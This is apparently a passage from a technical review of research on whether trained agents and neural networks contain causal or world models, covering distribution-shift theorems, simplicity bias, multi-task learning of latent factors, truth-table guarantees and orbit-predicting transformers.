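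Real agents make mistakes. If this agent's expected score can fall up to 0.05 below the best possible, it may switch slightly early or late. The tester can then say only that the risk is between 0.26 and 0.33 with smoking, and between 0.05 and 0.14 without. The tester can still tell that smoking raises the risk, but would miss an effect of two percentage points. In general, for small shortfalls in the agent's score, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph.

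The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the other variables that determine its score. This holds for most classification tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension to tasks where it does not. A more restrictive assumption is that the best decision depends on how common different situations are. This fails in the bit-string example without clerical errors, where each string has the same correct label however often it occurs. A classifier could therefore label every string correctly, under every change in the inputs, without containing any information about how the inputs arise. An agent needs a causal model when what it can see leaves the answer uncertain and the best guess depends on the circumstances. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment with uncertain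 effects.

Ordinary tests are far too narrow for the theorem to apply. A held-out set from the training source includes no shift, and the shifted test set in Camelyon17 includes one change of hospital. The theorem requires changes to every relevant variable, including those the model never sees, in every proportion. A team that could make all these changes could usually discover the causes without testing a model. Richens and Everitt expect that doing well under fewer shifts still implies some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

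The theorem is more useful as a limit on what training can guarantee. Suppose the training data show that a disease and a symptom occur together, but fit "the disease causes the symptom" and "the symptom causes the disease" equally well. Then no training method can guarantee good decisions under all the shifts, because anyone could work out from those decisions which causes the other, which the training data cannot determine. More data from the same source would not help. Unlabelled data from a new source might, for example if the symptom becomes more common after a change that affects only the disease.

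### Reaching distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can reach many different goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For any action that leads from one state to another with probability P, a tester can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

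√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.075 for sequences of 101 sub-goals and 0.024 for sequences of 1,001.

The tester again looks for the point where the agent's choice changes, this time by offering it two goals that cannot both be achieved. For example, one goal could be for an action to lead to a certain state at most k times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to do so more than k times. A capable agent will pursue the more likely goal, so if its choice changes near k = 30, P is about 0.3.

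The formula gives no useful limit when n is 1, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better for agents concerned only with the next state. Such an agent can be as good as possible at its goals even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. The next-token test has a similar weakness because it measures only one step ahead.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Agents trained on more data could reach longer sequences of goals, and the tester could recover the environment more accurately from their choices.

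Reaching many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with many shifts. If one variable affects another within a single time step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is the cause, using only how often their values occur together. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments.

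Both theorems concern the model a tester could work out from an agent's decisions. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorems do not prove that the agent uses such a model to plan, so the results do not show that the agent's internal parts match those of the true structure.

### When training prefers the simplest cue

Few teams can test a model this broadly, so it would help to know which rule training is likely to produce when more than one fits the data. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. Researchers have often used this bias to explain why networks do well on new data despite having enough parameters to memorise their training set.

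*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) showed how strong this bias can be. Each example contained 50 numbers, any one of which determined the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. On each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. After training, the networks' accuracy dropped to chance when the first number was scrambled, but scrambling all 49 others made no difference. A network trained on the first number and 249 banded ones also used only the first. Networks trained without the first number learned to use the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy.

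The bias can also lower held-out accuracy. In another experiment, the simple cue could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of the other cues, now with seven bands, always could. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out examples. Networks trained on the same amount of data without that cue scored 100%. Comparing held-out scores would have favoured the better rule, but when the simple cue was present, training never produced a network that used that rule, even after a search over four training settings. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which uses examples altered to fool the network, solved the problem in these datasets.

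These cues are artificial, and it is harder to say what counts as a simple cue in a photograph or a medical record. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early evidence came from partly synthetic datasets for this reason. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Simplicity bias makes high accuracy better evidence of structure when the true rule is simpler than every other rule that fits. If the stamp in the bit-string example always matched the label, a preference for simple rules would exclude nearly all the functions that fit the data. But it would also favour the wrong one of the two short rules, because "copy bit 3" needs one threshold, while "bit 1 differs from bit 2" needs two (the sum of the two bits must be above 0.5 and below 1.5).

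### Many tasks instead of one

The same preference can help if a model has to learn many tasks at once. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves this for data generated from latent factors that are each a single bit. The paper measures a function's complexity by its degree. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, any function of the bits is a sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. Copying a bit has degree 1, while checking whether bits A and B differ has degree 2 because it depends on A × B.

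Their ideal learner first computes some internal variables from the input, then computes the answer to each task from those variables. It solves every task perfectly while keeping the total degree of all these functions as low as possible. With only one task, the learner gains nothing by recovering the latent factors, because computing the answer directly from the input never has a higher total degree. With many tasks, the learner can reuse the internal variables, so the degree of the function that computes them becomes a negligible part of the total.

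The variables a model learns depend on its tasks. Suppose there are two latent factors, A and B, and three tasks: report A, report B, and report whether they differ.

| Internal variables | Degree for A | Degree for B | Degree for "A differs from B" | Average if tasks are equally common | Average if their shares are 40%, 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
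| A and "A differs from B" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.4 |

If the three tasks are equally common, learning A and B has no advantage over learning other variables. It has an advantage if the tasks that are simple in terms of A and B are more common. Zhang and colleagues proved that both results hold in general. If all possible tasks are equally likely, every set of variables that preserves the information is equally good. If tasks that are simple in terms of the true factors are even slightly more likely, then with enough tasks the learner recovers every factor, though not their order or which value of each counts as 1.

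This gets around the proof by Locatello and colleagues that unlabelled data cannot identify latent factors. It assumes that real tasks tend to be simple in terms of the true factors. That seems plausible, since people more often ask whether a photograph shows a dog than whether it either shows a dog or was taken indoors, but not both. But nobody can check the assumption directly without already knowing the factors. Real training also only approximates the ideal learner.

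Shah and colleagues trained their networks on a single task that one cue could solve, so their results are compatible with this theorem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in varied text is like learning many tasks at once, which might explain why researchers often find meaningful features in language models.

Even when recovering the factors makes a difference, held-out accuracy may not show it. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which two solutions make no errors on the training source, one using the true factors and the other computing the answer directly. After a particular shift, the first still makes no errors, but the second has a mean squared error above 1. With labels of 1 and −1, that is worse than always answering 0.

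### Guarantees for a whole truth table

Restricting what the learner can produce also makes the true rule more likely. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) does this for functions that label strings of bits. A truth table lists the label for every possible string, and the paper's method builds a logical formula from part of the table.

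The method first estimates each bit's influence, which is how often flipping that bit changes the label. It selects a few of the most influential bits and uses a standard program to find a short formula that predicts the labels from those bits. It then treats the remaining errors as a new labelling problem and repeats the procedure. Finally, it converts the combined formula into a neural network that gives the same answer as the formula for every string.

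Ghoukasian and Kratsios proved that with high probability, the share of the whole truth table that the network gets wrong is at most

C·√(m(2^S + S·ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T),

where B is the number of bits in a string, T is the number of training examples, m is the maximum number of rounds, δ is a permitted chance of failure, and C is a fixed constant. The important quantity is S, the largest number of bits that the remaining errors depend on in any round. With 20 bits and S = 2, the term 2^S is only 4, although the truth table has more than a million rows. The proof does not give a value for C, so the formula describes how the error shrinks with more data rather than guaranteeing a particular accuracy.

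The proof requires the training strings to be a uniform random sample of all strings, though another version covers other sources. It also requires data good enough to identify the most influential bits, and fresh examples in each round. The two experiments below show how much the result depends on whether the method suits the problem. In both, the labels depended on eight bits.

| | 15-bit strings | 23-bit strings |
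|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Bits the method could use per round | 8 | 6 |
| Accuracy of the method | 99.3% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy of the standard program used once on all the bits | 83.9% | 100% |

On the 15-bit strings, an ordinary network of similar size scored 72.7%. On the 23-bit strings, the ordinary network did better than the new method. One likely reason is that the new method estimates influence from pairs of training strings that differ in a single bit, and the 23-bit sample would contain only about one such pair for each bit on average, compared with about 15 in the 15-bit sample.

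Ghoukasian and Kratsios also certify which part of the network carries out each logical operation. The certificate shows exactly what the network computes, but does not prove that this is the true rule.

### How the orbit model represented position

A network's design and the format of its data also affect which rules are easy to learn. For example, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the usual activation functions in parts of a transformer with functions that either left a number unchanged or squared it. Squares help describe the path of a thrown ball. Both the original and the altered network had almost no training error, but the altered one better predicted the motion of balls with unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

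Liu and colleagues found that the data format partly caused the strange force formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained from an accurate orbit predictor. Vafa and colleagues had divided the range of each planetary coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the predictor a separate token for each bin instead of the coordinate's numerical value. Each token is assigned a random list of numbers at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the range.

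The network learned from the data only roughly which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each coordinate from the token embeddings, R² was about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, with little order inside each one. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, so a network that represents positions this poorly would struggle to calculate it.

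One solution is to give the network continuous coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but chose bins because bins gave better results. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up when a network predicts a long path by feeding its own predictions back in as input. With continuous coordinates, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this problem because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

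Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks using continuous coordinates predicted better than the best networks using bins at every training set size they tried. Without noise, the continuous networks could do worse than the best binned ones when there was a lot of data. A fair comparison of accuracy would therefore have favoured the format with the better map, but only after someone had solved the separate problem of accumulating errors.

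### Ellipses and forces

Even with better coordinates, the networks represented ellipses more accurately than forces until Liu and colleagues reduced the number of past positions a network can use (its context window) from 100 to two.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from where it is now. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

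The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last accounts for gravity. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions has to calculate something very close to the force. This makes it less surprising that a probe could read the force almost perfectly.

The longer window gave more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two, so it predicts better over long periods. A team that chose the window by held-out accuracy would have chosen the network that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Someone looking for an unknown law could try several windows, but would need something other than accuracy to choose among them.

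These results show that an ordinary transformer can represent gravitational force, and that the original failure was not an inevitable result of learning to predict. But Liu and colleagues studied a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They looked for force with probes and did not repeat the test in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict forces and searched for a formula, so the new network might still fail it. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that represents forces would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this.

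### More data and more varied data

More data improved the map of positions, but slowly. The original orbit model was trained on 20 billion tokens and still had a poor map. Liu and colleagues studied the problem in a simpler setting, where a point moves back and forth along a line. When the number of bins doubled, small networks needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. With 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the improvement from extra data slowed markedly. Representing each bin by a longer list of numbers hardly helped beyond a length of about eight, and sometimes made the map worse. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped far more, although very wide bins make predictions less precise.

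The kind of data can matter more than the amount. The taxi model learned Manhattan's streets more accurately from random walks than from shortest paths, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem depends on the mix of tasks as well as their number.

Training a network on more orbits of the same kind would be unlikely to make it compute forces instead of fitting ellipses, since fitting ellipses already predicts better. Training it on orbits disturbed by a second large planet might, because those orbits still follow Newton's law but are no longer exact ellipses. Liu and colleagues compared only networks trained on undisturbed orbits.
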